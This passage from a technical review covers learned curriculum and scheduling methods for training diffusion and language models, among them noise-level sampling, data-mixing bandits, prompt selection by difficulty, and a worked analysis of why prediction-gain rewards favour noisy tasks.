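Several methods from 2026 compute the sampling distribution directly from recent losses, without reinforcement learning. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) divides the path into 100 intervals, keeps a moving average of the loss at each boundary, and samples each interval in proportion to how much the loss rises across it. With four intervals and boundary losses of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the sampling probabilities would be 12.5%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The model learns its representation of text during the same run, so a noise distribution tuned at the start could be wrong later.

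*Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same rule to another kind of text diffusion. Its method stores recent losses in a buffer and refits the loss curve every 50 training steps. It can also use the final curve to place the generation steps, so that more of them fall at the noise levels where training concentrated.

How quickly the loss changes with the noise level is a better guide than the loss itself, because some of the error at each level cannot be removed. If the loss is almost the same at two neighbouring levels, the extra noise has destroyed little information about the image, and the model has little new to learn between them.

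Raya, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Scheduling as Information-Guided Allocation in Diffusion Training*, made this idea precise with InfoNoise. Let $x_\sigma = x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon$ be an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The conditional entropy $H[x_0\,|\,x_\sigma]$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the clean image, and a known result about Gaussian noise gives its growth rate:

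$$\frac{d}{d\sigma}H[x_0\,|\,x_\sigma] = \frac{\mathrm{mmse}(\sigma)}{\sigma^3},$$

where mmse is the squared error of the best possible denoiser. If this error is 0.5 at σ = 1 and 0.9 at σ = 2, the rates are 0.5 and about 0.11. The noisier level has the larger error but deserves less than a quarter of the effort.

The error of the best possible denoiser is unknown during training, so InfoNoise uses the model's own smoothed losses instead. Its estimate of the entropy rate is therefore poor at first, when further training would still remove most of the model's error. Dividing by σ³ also magnifies any mistake at low noise levels, so the method damps the estimate there. Finally, it divides by the weight that the training loss gives each level, so a level with twice the weight is sampled half as often for the same entropy rate.

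Raya and colleagues tested InfoNoise by changing only the noise distribution and keeping the model, loss weights and optimiser fixed. On image benchmarks, InfoNoise matched or slightly beat the existing schedules. On DNA sequences, text and other data that those schedules were not designed for, it reached the same quality with as little as a third of the compute. This difference is plausible because researchers have spent years tuning noise schedules for images, which leaves less room for improvement there.

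### The best allocation in theory

Ambrogioni, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Entropy*, asked which distribution would be optimal for a model that is already close to its best weights. They assume that a single setting of the weights is best at every noise level at once, so that the levels never compete permanently for capacity. After K training steps, the expected error at level τ is then approximately

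$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(A_\tau H^{-1}\,\Gamma\,H^{-1}\big).$$

H is the curvature of the loss and Γ is the noise in the gradients, both averaged over the noise levels sampled during training. $A_\tau$ converts errors in the weights into errors in the predictions at noise level τ.

With a single shared weight, the error is proportional to $\Gamma/H^2$, where $\Gamma$ is the gradient noise and $H$ is the curvature. Suppose two noise levels both have gradient noise of 1, but the first has curvature 1 and the second has curvature 2. Training only on the first gives an error factor of 1, splitting the steps equally gives 0.44, and training only on the second gives 0.25. Even the error at the first level is therefore lowest when all the training is on the second. More generally, Ambrogioni and colleagues proved that when training at one noise level affects the error at others, some optimal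 schedule uses only a finite number of levels.

That conclusion looks very different from what Kim's group observed, where concentrating training on some noise levels did serious harm at others. The proof doesn't cover that case, because it applies near a solution that suits every noise level, and most of a real training run takes place far from one.

If the levels learn independently, the best schedule is smooth. Suppose two learners have errors $c_1/n_1$ and $c_2/n_2$ after $n_1$ and $n_2$ training steps. For a fixed total number of steps, their combined error is lowest when $n_1/n_2 = \sqrt{c_1/c_2}$, so a level with four times the error constant should get twice the steps. With some further assumptions, this leads to a sampling density proportional to the square root of the entropy rate. Ambrogioni and colleagues present the result as support for InfoNoise, but InfoNoise samples in proportion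 to the entropy rate divided by the loss weight, so the two rules generally give different distributions.

In small tests, including one on MNIST digits, the square-root rule came close to the best schedule for neural networks. In larger experiments, it made training more efficient on discrete data and was competitive with standard schedules on images.

### Changing the distribution on a timetable

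Sun's two-phase schedule switches from Logit-Normal to uniform sampling without using any measurements from the training run. Sun attributes the worse final FID of Logit-Normal sampling alone to too little training near the two ends of the path, where the uniform phase adds more.

Uniform sampling also worked better in the second phase than a distribution that favoured the ends (FID 3.22 against 3.42). For the first phase, Sun recommends a Logit-Normal tilted towards noise, but a moderate tilt towards clean data did practically as well, scoring 3.24. A stronger one scored 3.67.

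The best schedule reached its lowest FID at 100,000 steps, whereas uniform sampling needed the full 150,000. This saves a third of the steps in a single run, but finding the schedule took several runs; Sun lists nine two-phase schedules. A learned scheduler would be useful if it could find the right time to switch phases within one run.

The right order may also depend on the task. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Weighting*, studied flow-matching models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to satisfy a reward, such as one for making images look more like cars. Rewards for car-like content generally worked best with a strong emphasis on high noise levels, and a reward for particular edge patterns with a milder emphasis. On three of the image rewards, moving the emphasis from high to low noise during training beat the best fixed weighting tested.

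Ma and colleagues also measured whether gradients at different noise levels point in the same direction. An update at one level lowers the loss at another when their gradients agree and raises it when they oppose. In successful fine-tuning of image models, gradients agreed across only some levels. In robot controllers trained from scratch, they agreed broadly at first but less so later, so Ma and colleagues tested the opposite order for that kind of task. If agreement varies this much, the interference that Kim's group found in one diffusion model may be weaker or stronger in other models.

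Ma and colleagues tried choosing a fixed weighting by successive halving, which trains all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half, and repeats. This required about half as much training as running every candidate in full, and it matched or beat the standard weighting on most tasks, although it did not find the best weighting for a robot called Spot. Halving works only if the early leaders stay ahead. On Sun's CIFAR-10 runs, a comparison at 60,000 steps could have eliminated uniform sampling, which eventually beat every other fixed sampler.

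### Adjusting the gap between neighbouring levels

Consistency distillation also allows adjustment of the gap between the two neighbouring points that each training step compares. When the gap is tiny, the two predictions are nearly identical and the student learns little from each step, while a larger gap gives it more to learn at once.

The Curriculum Consistency Model, a distillation method from 2024, tries to keep this difficulty the same at every noise level. It measures the disagreement between student and teacher by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image similarity. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

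$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error}),$$

so a mean squared error of 0.001 gives 30 decibels and an error of 0.0001 gives 40. With a fixed gap, the two predictions agree much more closely at low noise than at high noise. The method therefore has the teacher take more steps at low noise before the comparison, until the disagreement is large enough.

*Adaptive Discretization for Consistency Models* (2025) chooses the gap by solving a constrained optimisation problem. The objective is to keep the two neighbouring predictions close, so that the student can learn the step. This objective alone would shrink the gap to zero, so a constraint limits the error of the target prediction relative to the clean image. A Lagrange multiplier, which sets the relative weight of the two goals, combines them into one expression. The Gauss-Newton method then approximates the prediction as a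 linear function of the gap, which gives a quadratic problem that can be solved directly.

Neither method changes how often training visits a noise level. CACFM's scheduler changes how often training visits each stage but, unlike these methods, does not control the gap within a stage. A system could combine the two approaches, but the scheduler's reward would then be harder to interpret, because a wider gap can raise the consistency loss even if the student has not got worse.

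### A curriculum that nobody scheduled

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training distribution changes without a scheduler. DiffusionGemma writes text in blocks of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Each block starts as random tokens. On each pass, the model predicts every token in the block, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and replaces the rest with new random tokens.

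The program stops before the maximum number of passes if the model's most likely tokens are the same as on the previous pass and the average entropy of its predictions is at most 0.005. Entropy, measured here in natural-log units, is zero when the model is certain. If each token had only two candidates, this threshold would correspond to about 99.94% confidence in the more likely one.

Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to restore corrupted text at noise levels drawn uniformly. In the second, it generates its own examples over multiple passes and is trained both to earn a high reward and to use fewer passes. Early in the second phase, its confidence is low, so the stopping rule triggers late and each example takes many passes. As its confidence grows, each example takes fewer. Google DeepMind calls this an implicit curriculum and reports that the model kept getting faster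 with further training, even after the reward had levelled off.

This signal proved unreliable when Google DeepMind tested the model from the end of the first phase with a limit of 48 passes. The model often began a sensible chain of reasoning and then kept repeating the same tokens. Repeated tokens are easy to predict, so the entropy fell sharply and the stopping rule ended generation early. The model appeared to need few passes, but its answers were poor. This happened in an evaluation rather than during the curriculum, but the curriculum depends on the same stopping rule. If the model had looped often while generating its own training examples, those examples would have become shorter because of the repetition, not because the model needed fewer passes.

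The second phase guards against this in two ways. The model generates its training examples with a higher limit on passes, a setting in which the first-phase model performed much better. Looping answers are also unlikely to earn a high reward. After this phase, the model scored 10 points higher on a combined reasoning and coding measure and produced nearly 20 tokens per pass, up from about 5. Google DeepMind says this training removed the vast majority of the loops. In rare cases the released model still repeats a common word endlessly, which the report attributes to the small number of passes.

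## Learned choice of data and tasks in language-model training

Learned schedulers for language models work in the same loop as those for image models. They may choose among data domains or prompts, or set a teacher's share, and some write new questions during the run.

### A bandit over text sources

The Pile, an open 825-gigabyte collection of pretraining text, has 22 domains, including Wikipedia, GitHub code and medical papers. A data-mixing method sets each domain's share of the training batches. Most comparisons between methods use perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

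*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (Albalak, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early learned method, Online Data Mixing (ODM). ODM is a bandit with one option per domain, and the reward for choosing a domain is the current training loss on it. The bandit therefore favours text that the model predicts badly. Training computes this loss anyway, so the method adds almost no computation. As with noise levels, though, training can't remove all of the loss, so a domain full of serial numbers would keep earning high rewards while the model learned little from it.

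With K domains, ODM samples domain i at step t with probability

$$\pi_t(i) = (1-K\varepsilon_t)\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon_{t-1}\hat R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\varepsilon_{t-1}\hat R_j}} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t=\min\Big\{\tfrac1K,\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln K}{K\,t}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat R_i$ is a moving average of the domain's loss divided by its sampling probability. The exploration rate ε shrinks during the run, as in most bandits, but it also multiplies the reward estimates in the exponent, so the learned preferences weaken too. At step 10,000, with 22 domains, ε is about 0.0037. Suppose two domains each have a sampling probability of 1/22, and their losses are 2 and 3. The printed algorithm updates a domain's estimate only when it has sampled that domain, so the two estimates settle near 44 and 66. The exponential term is then larger for the harder domain by a factor of $e^{0.0037\times 22}$, or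 about 9%. At step 100,000, the end of the run, the difference is about 3%.

With these settings, ODM stays close to uniform sampling for most of the run. Albalak and colleagues observed that its overall mix was closer to uniform than the weights recommended for The Pile. On a one-billion-parameter model, ODM needed 19% fewer steps than the best competing method to reach the same perplexity. However, the comparison did not include a run with equal shares, and the reported perplexity weights all 22 domains equally. Some of ODM's advantage may therefore come from moving towards equal shares rather than learning which domains are useful.

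### Equal shares as a baseline

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared four other mixing methods (Data Mixing Laws, Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE) with stratified sampling, which draws equally from each source. Stratified sampling needs no extra training runs, while each of the four methods needs at least one. The test used models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a cleaned pretraining corpus. Each method did worse than stratified sampling on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 perplexity points.

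To find out why, Chen and colleagues showed that all four methods assume a simple relation between the shares and the losses. For the three that adjust shares during a training run, the relation is

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^{t} - b^t\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of domain j, $A_{ij}$ describes how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i, and $b^t$ is a scale factor. The methods then multiply each share by an exponential of the domain's total effect and rescale the shares to sum to one:

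$$p_j \leftarrow \frac{p_j\,e^{\eta\sum_i A_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{\eta\sum_i A_{ik}}}.$$

In an example with two domains, code and prose, and a scale factor of 1, a round of pure code lowers the code loss by 0.04 and the prose loss by 0.02. A round of pure prose lowers the prose loss by 0.05 but raises the code loss by 0.01. The total reductions are 0.06 for code and 0.04 for prose. With equal starting shares and η = 10, code's share rises to 55%. A rule that used only each domain's effect on its own loss would compare 0.04 with 0.05 and raise prose's share instead. DoReMi's matrix leaves out all effects between domains.

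The assumed relations fitted the measured losses well, with an average R² of 0.969. The methods went wrong in the entries of A, which could differ greatly from the values fitted to real training runs. Methods with larger errors tended to do worse relative to stratified sampling (equal shares). Chen and colleagues then built a method, also called Aioli, that estimates A from the losses and shares earlier in the same run. It beat stratified sampling on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 perplexity points on average.

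These models were small, and equal shares naturally suit the goal of low average perplexity over all domains. An unequal mix could still be much better for a particular skill. But the result shows that any learned mixing method should be compared with equal shares.

### Rewarding domains that help the others

Ma, Dang and Liao (2025), in *AC-ODM*, replaced ODM's loss reward with an estimate of how much training on one domain helps the rest. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on domain i, the reward for that domain is

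$$W_i = \Big\langle g_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i} g_j\Big\rangle.$$

To a first approximation, a small update of size η on domain i lowers the other domains' combined loss by $\eta W_i$. Suppose a model has two weights and its gradients are (1, 0) for code, (0.6, 0.8) for web pages and (−0.5, 0.5) for legal text. The rewards $W_i$ are 0.1, 0.7 and −0.4. Web pages get the highest reward because updating on them lowers the other two domains' combined loss the most.

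AC-ODM's reward is a version of the one Kim's group used for noise levels, which measures the change in loss at every level, but it takes less compute. Unlike that reward, it leaves out each domain's effect on itself. A domain whose gradient is at right angles to all the others therefore gets no reward, even if the model still has much to learn from it. AC-ODM's reward is also closely related to DoGE, one of the methods that did not consistently beat equal shares. In the notation above, DoGE fills A with inner products of gradients and adds up each column, and AC-ODM does nearly the same but skips the diagonal.

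AC-ODM's scheduler uses two small networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the state as input and outputs one number per domain, which a softmax turns into shares. The state contains the step number, the number of samples seen from each domain, the losses and their latest changes, and, for selected layers, the size of the weights and of their latest changes. The critic replaces CACFM's Q-table and learns from a similar update, while the actor learns to choose shares to which the critic assigns higher values. To save time, AC-ODM computes the reward from only three blocks of the billion-parameter model.

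The actor can learn during the main run, or it can learn on a smaller proxy model and then guide the main run without further training. The paper's headline figure, 66% fewer steps than ODM, comes from the proxy version and excludes the proxy's own training, which the table includes. The hours in each row are the time needed to reach ODM's final perplexity, and are calculated from the published step counts, times per step and speedups. PiKE is a competing method that adjusts shares according to conflicts between gradients.

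| Method | Proxy steps | Main steps | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODM | none | 41,667 | 28.6 |
| PiKE | none | 31,250 | 22.0 |
| AC-ODM, no proxy | none | 28,356 | 19.5 |
| AC-ODM, 410M proxy | 28,690 | 12,010 | 19.5 |
| AC-ODM, 160M proxy | 28,690 | 12,500 | 13.7 |

With the larger proxy, the total time is the same as with no proxy. A proxy saves time if it is much smaller than the main model, or if several main runs use the same trained actor.

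Ma and colleagues included an equal-shares run on SlimPajama. Their figures imply that final perplexity was about 5.5% lower than in that run with the best competing online method, and 16.5% lower with AC-ODM using the larger proxy. These margins, which come from a larger model and a different set of methods, are more encouraging than Aioli's results. How finely the data is divided into domains also matters. When Ma's group merged The Pile's 22 domains into 11 and then 5, AC-ODM's perplexity halfway through training rose from 13.43 to 13.85 and 14.09. They suggest that helpful and harmful effects cancel inside a merged group.

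The coding results are much harder to believe. AC-ODM's billion-parameter model reportedly solved 72.6% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, at the first attempt after training on 50 billion tokens. In *Data Mixing Agent* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model three times as large solved 27.3% after training on 100 billion tokens of general text and then on code alone. AC-ODM's scheduler even reduced the share of GitHub code in the training data. The HumanEval scores are best ignored until someone reproduces them.

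### A scheduler trained before the run

Yang and colleagues wanted to train a general language model in mathematics without weakening its other abilities. Training on mathematics alone raised their 3-billion-parameter model's average on four maths benchmarks from 8.9% to 32.8%, but lowered its average on eight general benchmarks from 52.8% to 41.4%. Mixing maths with general text can reduce this decline. Their scheduler, the Data Mixing Agent, learns from many small practice runs how to change the mix, then guides the large run.

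1. A program generates 384 sequences of data mixes, each with up to 80 steps. Some follow sensible rules closely, such as changing the mix gradually and moving towards maths. Others are much more random, so that the records include bad decisions.
2. A small model with 50 million parameters trains on each sequence. After every step, the program measures the probability that it gives to the correct answers on 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU and 500 maths problems from MATH.
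3. The agent, a transformer with 2.1 million parameters, first learns to imitate the 96 sequences that follow the rules most closely.
4. It then learns from all the sequences by reinforcement learning.

The state is the history of mixes and test scores. The action is a new mix over 52 domains, made up of 26 topics in general text and the same 26 in maths text. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the general and maths scores, the reward at step t is

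$$r_t = \tfrac12\big(S_1^{t}+S_2^{t}\big) - \tfrac12\big(S_1^{t-1}+S_2^{t-1}\big).$$

The program standardises both scores so that neither dominates because of its scale. If the general score falls by 0.1 standard deviations and the maths score rises by 0.5, the reward is 0.2, so a larger gain in maths can outweigh some forgetting. CACFM's reward, by contrast, comes from the same kind of loss that trains the student.

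When ordinary Q-learning learns from recorded runs, it may greatly overestimate the value of a mix that no practice run tried, and no new experience corrects the estimate. The agent therefore uses conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for random mixes relative to those for recorded mixes.

The table shows average accuracy over all 12 benchmarks for three starting models, each pretrained on a different general corpus. Here the agent controls only the split between general and maths text. RegMix chooses one fixed mix after testing many mixes on small models.

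| Starting corpus | RegMix | Agent, imitation only | Agent with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 44.01 | 44.95 | 47.03 |
| Fineweb-Edu | 43.83 | 45.23 | 45.48 |
| Nemotron-CC | 44.13 | 44.12 | 45.80 |

Reinforcement learning adds between 0.25 and 2.08 points. On Fineweb-Edu, most of the advantage over RegMix was already present after imitation, so that part came from rules that people wrote.

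MMLU and MATH appear both in the reward and in the final evaluation, although the reward uses different questions. This overlap explains little of the improvement, because on DCLM the agent leads RegMix by 3.0 points over all 12 benchmarks and by about 2.7 when MMLU and MATH are excluded. The learned schedule begins with more general text, quickly raises the share of maths, and then brings some general text back.

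The practice runs took 1,996 GPU-hours, slightly more than one guided run of the large model on DCLM. That much compute would be hard to justify for a single run, but the agent also worked on new starting models without retraining. When the agent guided training on code instead of maths, the trained model averaged 46.3% overall, ahead of RegMix's 44.9%. Its code score was 28.1%, below the 32.6% from training only on code.

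### Problems that the model solves half the time

After pretraining, a language model can improve through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to that prompt. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

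Let p be the probability that the model solves a prompt. The variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at p = 0.95. The same expression gives the gradient in a simple case. If a single weight θ controls success through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p),$$

so the gradient is about five times larger for the prompt that the model solves half the time. With groups of eight answers, the prompt at p = 0.95 gives eight correct answers, and so no update, about 66% of the time. The prompt at p = 0.5 gives a unanimous group less than 1% of the time.

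Some algorithms divide the advantages by their standard deviation. The gradient is then proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the ratio between the two prompts falls from about 5.3 to 2.3. Half-solved prompts still produce the largest gradient, but there is less reason to concentrate on them.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, describe the preference for intermediate difficulty as a widely used principle in automatic curricula. *Self-Evolving Curriculum* (2025) builds a learned scheduler on it. The options are categories of problems, such as difficulty levels, and each iteration runs as follows:

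1. The scheduler keeps an estimated value for each category and samples categories through a softmax, so that higher values get more prompts.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the checker marks them.
3. The model trains on the advantages in the usual way.
4. The reward for a category is the average absolute advantage of its answers.
5. The scheduler moves the category's value a fraction of the way towards this reward.

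Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected absolute advantage in a large group is 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. Suppose the model solves easy problems 95% of the time, medium ones 50% and hard ones 2%. The scheduler's rewards are then about 0.10, 0.50 and 0.04, and with a softmax temperature of 0.2, medium problems get 81% of the prompts. If the success rates later rise to 99%, 90% and 30%, the rewards become 0.02, 0.18 and 0.42, and the curriculum shifts without a preset schedule to give hard problems about 70% of the prompts.

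The absolute advantage is more informative than a category's average success rate. If the model always solves half the prompts in a category and never solves the other half, the average is 50% but every advantage is zero. The scheduler is still a bandit, so it does not estimate whether practice on medium problems will make hard ones learnable later.

A large gradient also doesn't guarantee useful learning. A model that guesses coin tosses is right half the time and gets large positive and negative advantages, but it has nothing to learn.

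### A proof that choosing prompts can save effort

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* that a model can need far less training data if its own mistakes determine what it trains on. They call this autocurriculum.

In the main setting, a teacher can write a correct solution to any prompt, but each solution takes a lot of resources. A verifier can check whether a final answer is right with far fewer. The algorithm, AutoTune, trains a new model in each round. It uses the verifier to find prompts that the current models, taken together, get wrong, and the teacher writes solutions to those prompts only. The new model trains on these solutions until at most a quarter of its answers on that harder set are wrong. The final system combines the answers of all the models. This is the idea behind boosting, a classical method that builds an accurate predictor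 out of several weak ones.

Let d measure the complexity of the class of models and ε the error rate that the learner must reach. Ignoring constants and some slowly growing factors, the number of teacher solutions is

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ without a curriculum, and }\ d\,\log\frac1\varepsilon\ \text{ with AutoTune.}$$

For d = 1,000 and an error rate ε of 1%, AutoTune needs about 4,600 solutions from the teacher instead of 100,000. At 0.1%, it needs about 6,900 instead of a million. It still needs about d/ε prompts, but the verifier handles most of them without the teacher.

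The paper has a similar result for reinforcement learning, where the learner starts from a reference model. The number of answers that models generate falls from about dC/ε to about dC log(1/ε) + d/ε, where C measures how poorly the reference model covers correct solutions. With d = 1,000, C = 100 and ε = 1%, the number falls from ten million to about 560,000.

The theorems make no assumption about how difficult the prompts are, but they do assume that:

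- some model in the class solves every prompt, apart from a set of probability zero
- the teacher's solutions come from that perfect model
- the verifier never makes a mistake
- the training prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

The result with the formula above also assumes that models are deterministic and that each prompt has one correct answer, although the paper later covers more general models.

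These theorems do not prove that Self-Evolving Curriculum works. AutoTune picks prompts that the current models get wrong, including ones they never solve, which a teacher can explain. In reinforcement learning without a teacher, prompts that the model never solves give no gradient. The theorems also count solutions and generated answers, and assume that each round of training succeeds, so they do not establish how well gradient descent would do on a real network.

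### A teacher's share on a fixed timetable

An agent acts over many turns, for example by opening a drawer in a simulated house and then reading what is inside. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn and the teacher scores its choices. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* shows that small mistakes lead the student into situations the teacher rarely encounters, which makes the teacher's predictions less reliable. The teacher's perplexity on the student's text rose with each turn, and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200.

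In the paper's method, Guided-OPD, the teacher takes some of the turns, with a probability that falls along a cosine curve. In a run of T steps, it is

$$\beta_t = \tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{0.8\,T}\Big)$$

for the first 80% of training, and zero afterwards. The probability is 85% after a fifth of the run, 50% after two-fifths and 15% after three-fifths. Even at 15%, only about 4% of 20-turn episodes have no teacher turn at all. The last fifth of the run therefore matters, because only then does the student practise every episode alone, as it will have to after training.

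When the student takes a turn, the loss penalises it for choices to which the teacher gives low probability. When the teacher takes a turn, the loss penalises the student for giving low probability to choices that the teacher might make.

Guided-OPD raised success rates by an average of 25.5% over ordinary on-policy distillation, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher and three smaller students. The smallest student gained the most, 32.8%. These are relative gains, not percentage points, and they come from the whole method, including the change of loss.

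A fixed timetable withdraws the teacher's help at the same step however quickly the student learns, so some students get help they don't need and others lose it too early. A learned scheduler could instead lower β when the teacher's perplexity on the student's turns falls. But repetitive text also has low perplexity, as DiffusionGemma's loops showed, so the scheduler could withdraw help because the student had started repeating itself. The fixed timetable avoids that risk, and its designers know the mix at every step before the run begins.

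### Schedulers that write their own questions

A scheduler that chooses among existing prompts eventually runs out of useful ones. *R-Zero* (2025) instead trains one language model to write questions and another to solve them, with no human-written answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label for training. If $\hat p$ is the fraction of answers that match this label, the question writer earns an uncertainty reward of

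$$r = 1-2\,\big|\hat p-\tfrac12\big|.$$

If nine of ten answers to a question agree, the reward is 0.2, and if five agree, it is the maximum of 1. As in Self-Evolving Curriculum, the aim is to find questions at the edge of the solver's ability, where the gradient is largest.

However, $\hat p$ measures how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose the writer asks how long a 60-kilometre journey takes at 30 kilometres an hour "with a stop", without giving the length of the stop. If half of the solver's answers ignore the stop and the rest guess various lengths, the question earns the full reward. A clear question that the solver gets right nine times out of ten earns only a fifth of that reward. The unclear question's label is an arbitrary guess, but the solver trains on it as if it were correct.

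The R-Zero paper reports that these labels became less accurate over successive iterations. Unclear questions would cause this decline, but so would clear questions that are harder, because the solver's most common answer to them is wrong more often. The decline therefore does not show how many questions were badly posed. In either case, the reward does nothing to prevent it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialEvo*, avoided this by allowing only questions that a program can answer. Their model receives pictures of a room and writes questions about distances, sizes and directions. A language model extracts the objects and picture numbers from each question, and a program checks whether the question makes sense in a three-dimensional scan of the room. A question about an object that is not there earns a negative reward. For a valid question, the program computes the answer from the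 scan. When Li and colleagues replaced the computed answers with majority votes, performance fell more than with any other change they tested.

They describe these answers as free of noise, which is too strong. The language model can misread a question, and the program would then correctly answer a different question from the one asked. Still, the label no longer depends on the solver's own answers. The approach requires an exact way to check answers, which most open-ended questions lack.

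SpatialEvo also has a scheduler, which chooses among 16 types of question and favours those with the lowest past accuracy, rather than problems the solver gets right about half the time. If the solver almost never succeeds at some type, the scheduler keeps choosing it, even though the answers in nearly every group are all wrong and so give no gradient.

### Language models that plan the curriculum

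Two papers from October 2026 use a language model to judge which training would help most. Pappalardo and colleagues trained an agent on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game in which some skills are necessary for others. Recent progress on a goal does not show whether it will help with later ones, so before training they asked a language model which goals would make others easier to learn. The scheduler then gave more weight to progress on goals that could help with many unsolved ones. This helped most when the aim was a single difficult goal, including some on which a scheduler using progress alone achieved almost nothing. Over the full set, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours. The language model's judgements covered only ways in which goals help each other, so the scheduler could not anticipate when practice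 on one would damage another. *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's harness, the prompts, tools and control code around a language model, without changing the model's weights. The system groups failures by probable cause, and a language model scores each group on whether the problem persists, how easy it looks to fix, how widely a fix would help and what else it might break. A bandit uses these scores to choose which failures to work on next. Compared with a fixed order of training scenarios, this raised success by 4.4 percentage points on GAIA2 and 7.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, two benchmarks for agents. In both systems, part of the signal is a language model's forecast, not a measurement, so its value depends on how well that model can predict the effects of training on the learner.

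## What the scheduler's reward pays for

A learned scheduler gives more training to the options that have recently earned more reward. This helps the generator only if the reward rises because the generator is learning, but noisy data, larger losses at one stage than another, or an outdated baseline can also raise it. A designer can work out these effects before starting a run from the reward formula and the rule that updates the generator's weights.

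### Ways to measure progress

The most direct measure compares the loss on a training batch before and after the update. Graves and colleagues call it prediction gain. If θ stands for the network's weights before training on batch x, and θ′ for the weights afterwards, prediction gain is

$$L(x,\theta)-L(x,\theta').$$

A batch whose loss falls from 1.30 to 1.26 has a prediction gain of 0.04. Graves and colleagues used the same bandit to compare this signal with several alternatives.

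| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prediction gain | Fall in loss on the batch just used for training |
| Gradient prediction gain | Squared length of the gradient on that batch |
| Self-prediction gain | Fall in loss on a fresh batch from the same task |
| Target prediction gain | Fall in loss on a fresh batch from the target task |
| Mean prediction gain | Fall in loss on a fresh batch from a random task |
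| Variational complexity gain | Rise in the information stored in the weights |
| L2 gain | Rise in the sum of the squared weights |

The last two signals come from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data given the model. Storing more information in the weights is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the description of the model. Model complexity should therefore grow most when the network trains on data from which it can generalise.

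To measure complexity, Graves and colleagues trained networks in which each weight has a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. Complexity is the KL divergence between these distributions and a prior. Suppose the prior for one weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an update moves the weight's mean from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves its standard deviation at 1, complexity rises from 0.045 to 0.125, a gain of 0.08. For networks with ordinary weights, L2 gain is a rough substitute. Both complexity signals also have gradient versions, which estimate the rise in complexity from its slope.

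The program divides each signal by the batch's processing time to favour fast progress. It then clips the result at the 20th and 80th percentiles of past values and rescales it to between −1 and 1, so a single unusual batch has little influence on the bandit.

### Why prediction gain favours noisy tasks

Assume training uses plain gradient descent with a small learning rate α. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on batch x, and let $\bar g$ be the average gradient over all batches from the task. The update changes the weights by −αg(x).

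To a first approximation, the loss on the same batch falls by $\alpha\|g(x)\|^2$. The expected loss on the whole task falls by $\alpha\,\bar g\cdot g(x)$, which averages $\alpha\|\bar g\|^2$ over many batches. This average is the true learning progress. The average prediction gain is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|g(x)\|^2=\alpha\|\bar g\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|g(x)-\bar g\|^2.$$

The last term is the learning rate times the variance of the gradient. If two tasks offer equal progress, the noisier one therefore has the higher prediction gain. (The published equation omits the learning rate in front of the variance. Graves and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 in most experiments, so anyone who took the printed equation literally would overestimate the bias by a factor of 100,000.)

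Suppose a model has one weight and a learning rate of 0.01. On task A, every batch has a gradient of 1. On task B, half the batches have a gradient of 3 and the other half −1, so the average is also 1. True progress is 0.01 per update on both tasks. The average prediction gain is 0.01 on A but 0.01 × (9 + 1)/2 = 0.05 on B, so the scheduler gets five times as much reward for choosing B.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks both terms equally. Larger batches help because they reduce gradient variance. If the examples are independent, the gradient of a batch of 32 has one thirty-second of the variance of a single example's gradient.

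Gradient prediction gain has the same bias, since it is the squared gradient norm itself. It also doesn't account for curvature. If the loss surface curves sharply, a large gradient can make the update overshoot, and the loss can rise even on the batch that produced the gradient. Prediction gain would then be negative, but gradient prediction gain would still be large and positive.

### The cost of a second batch

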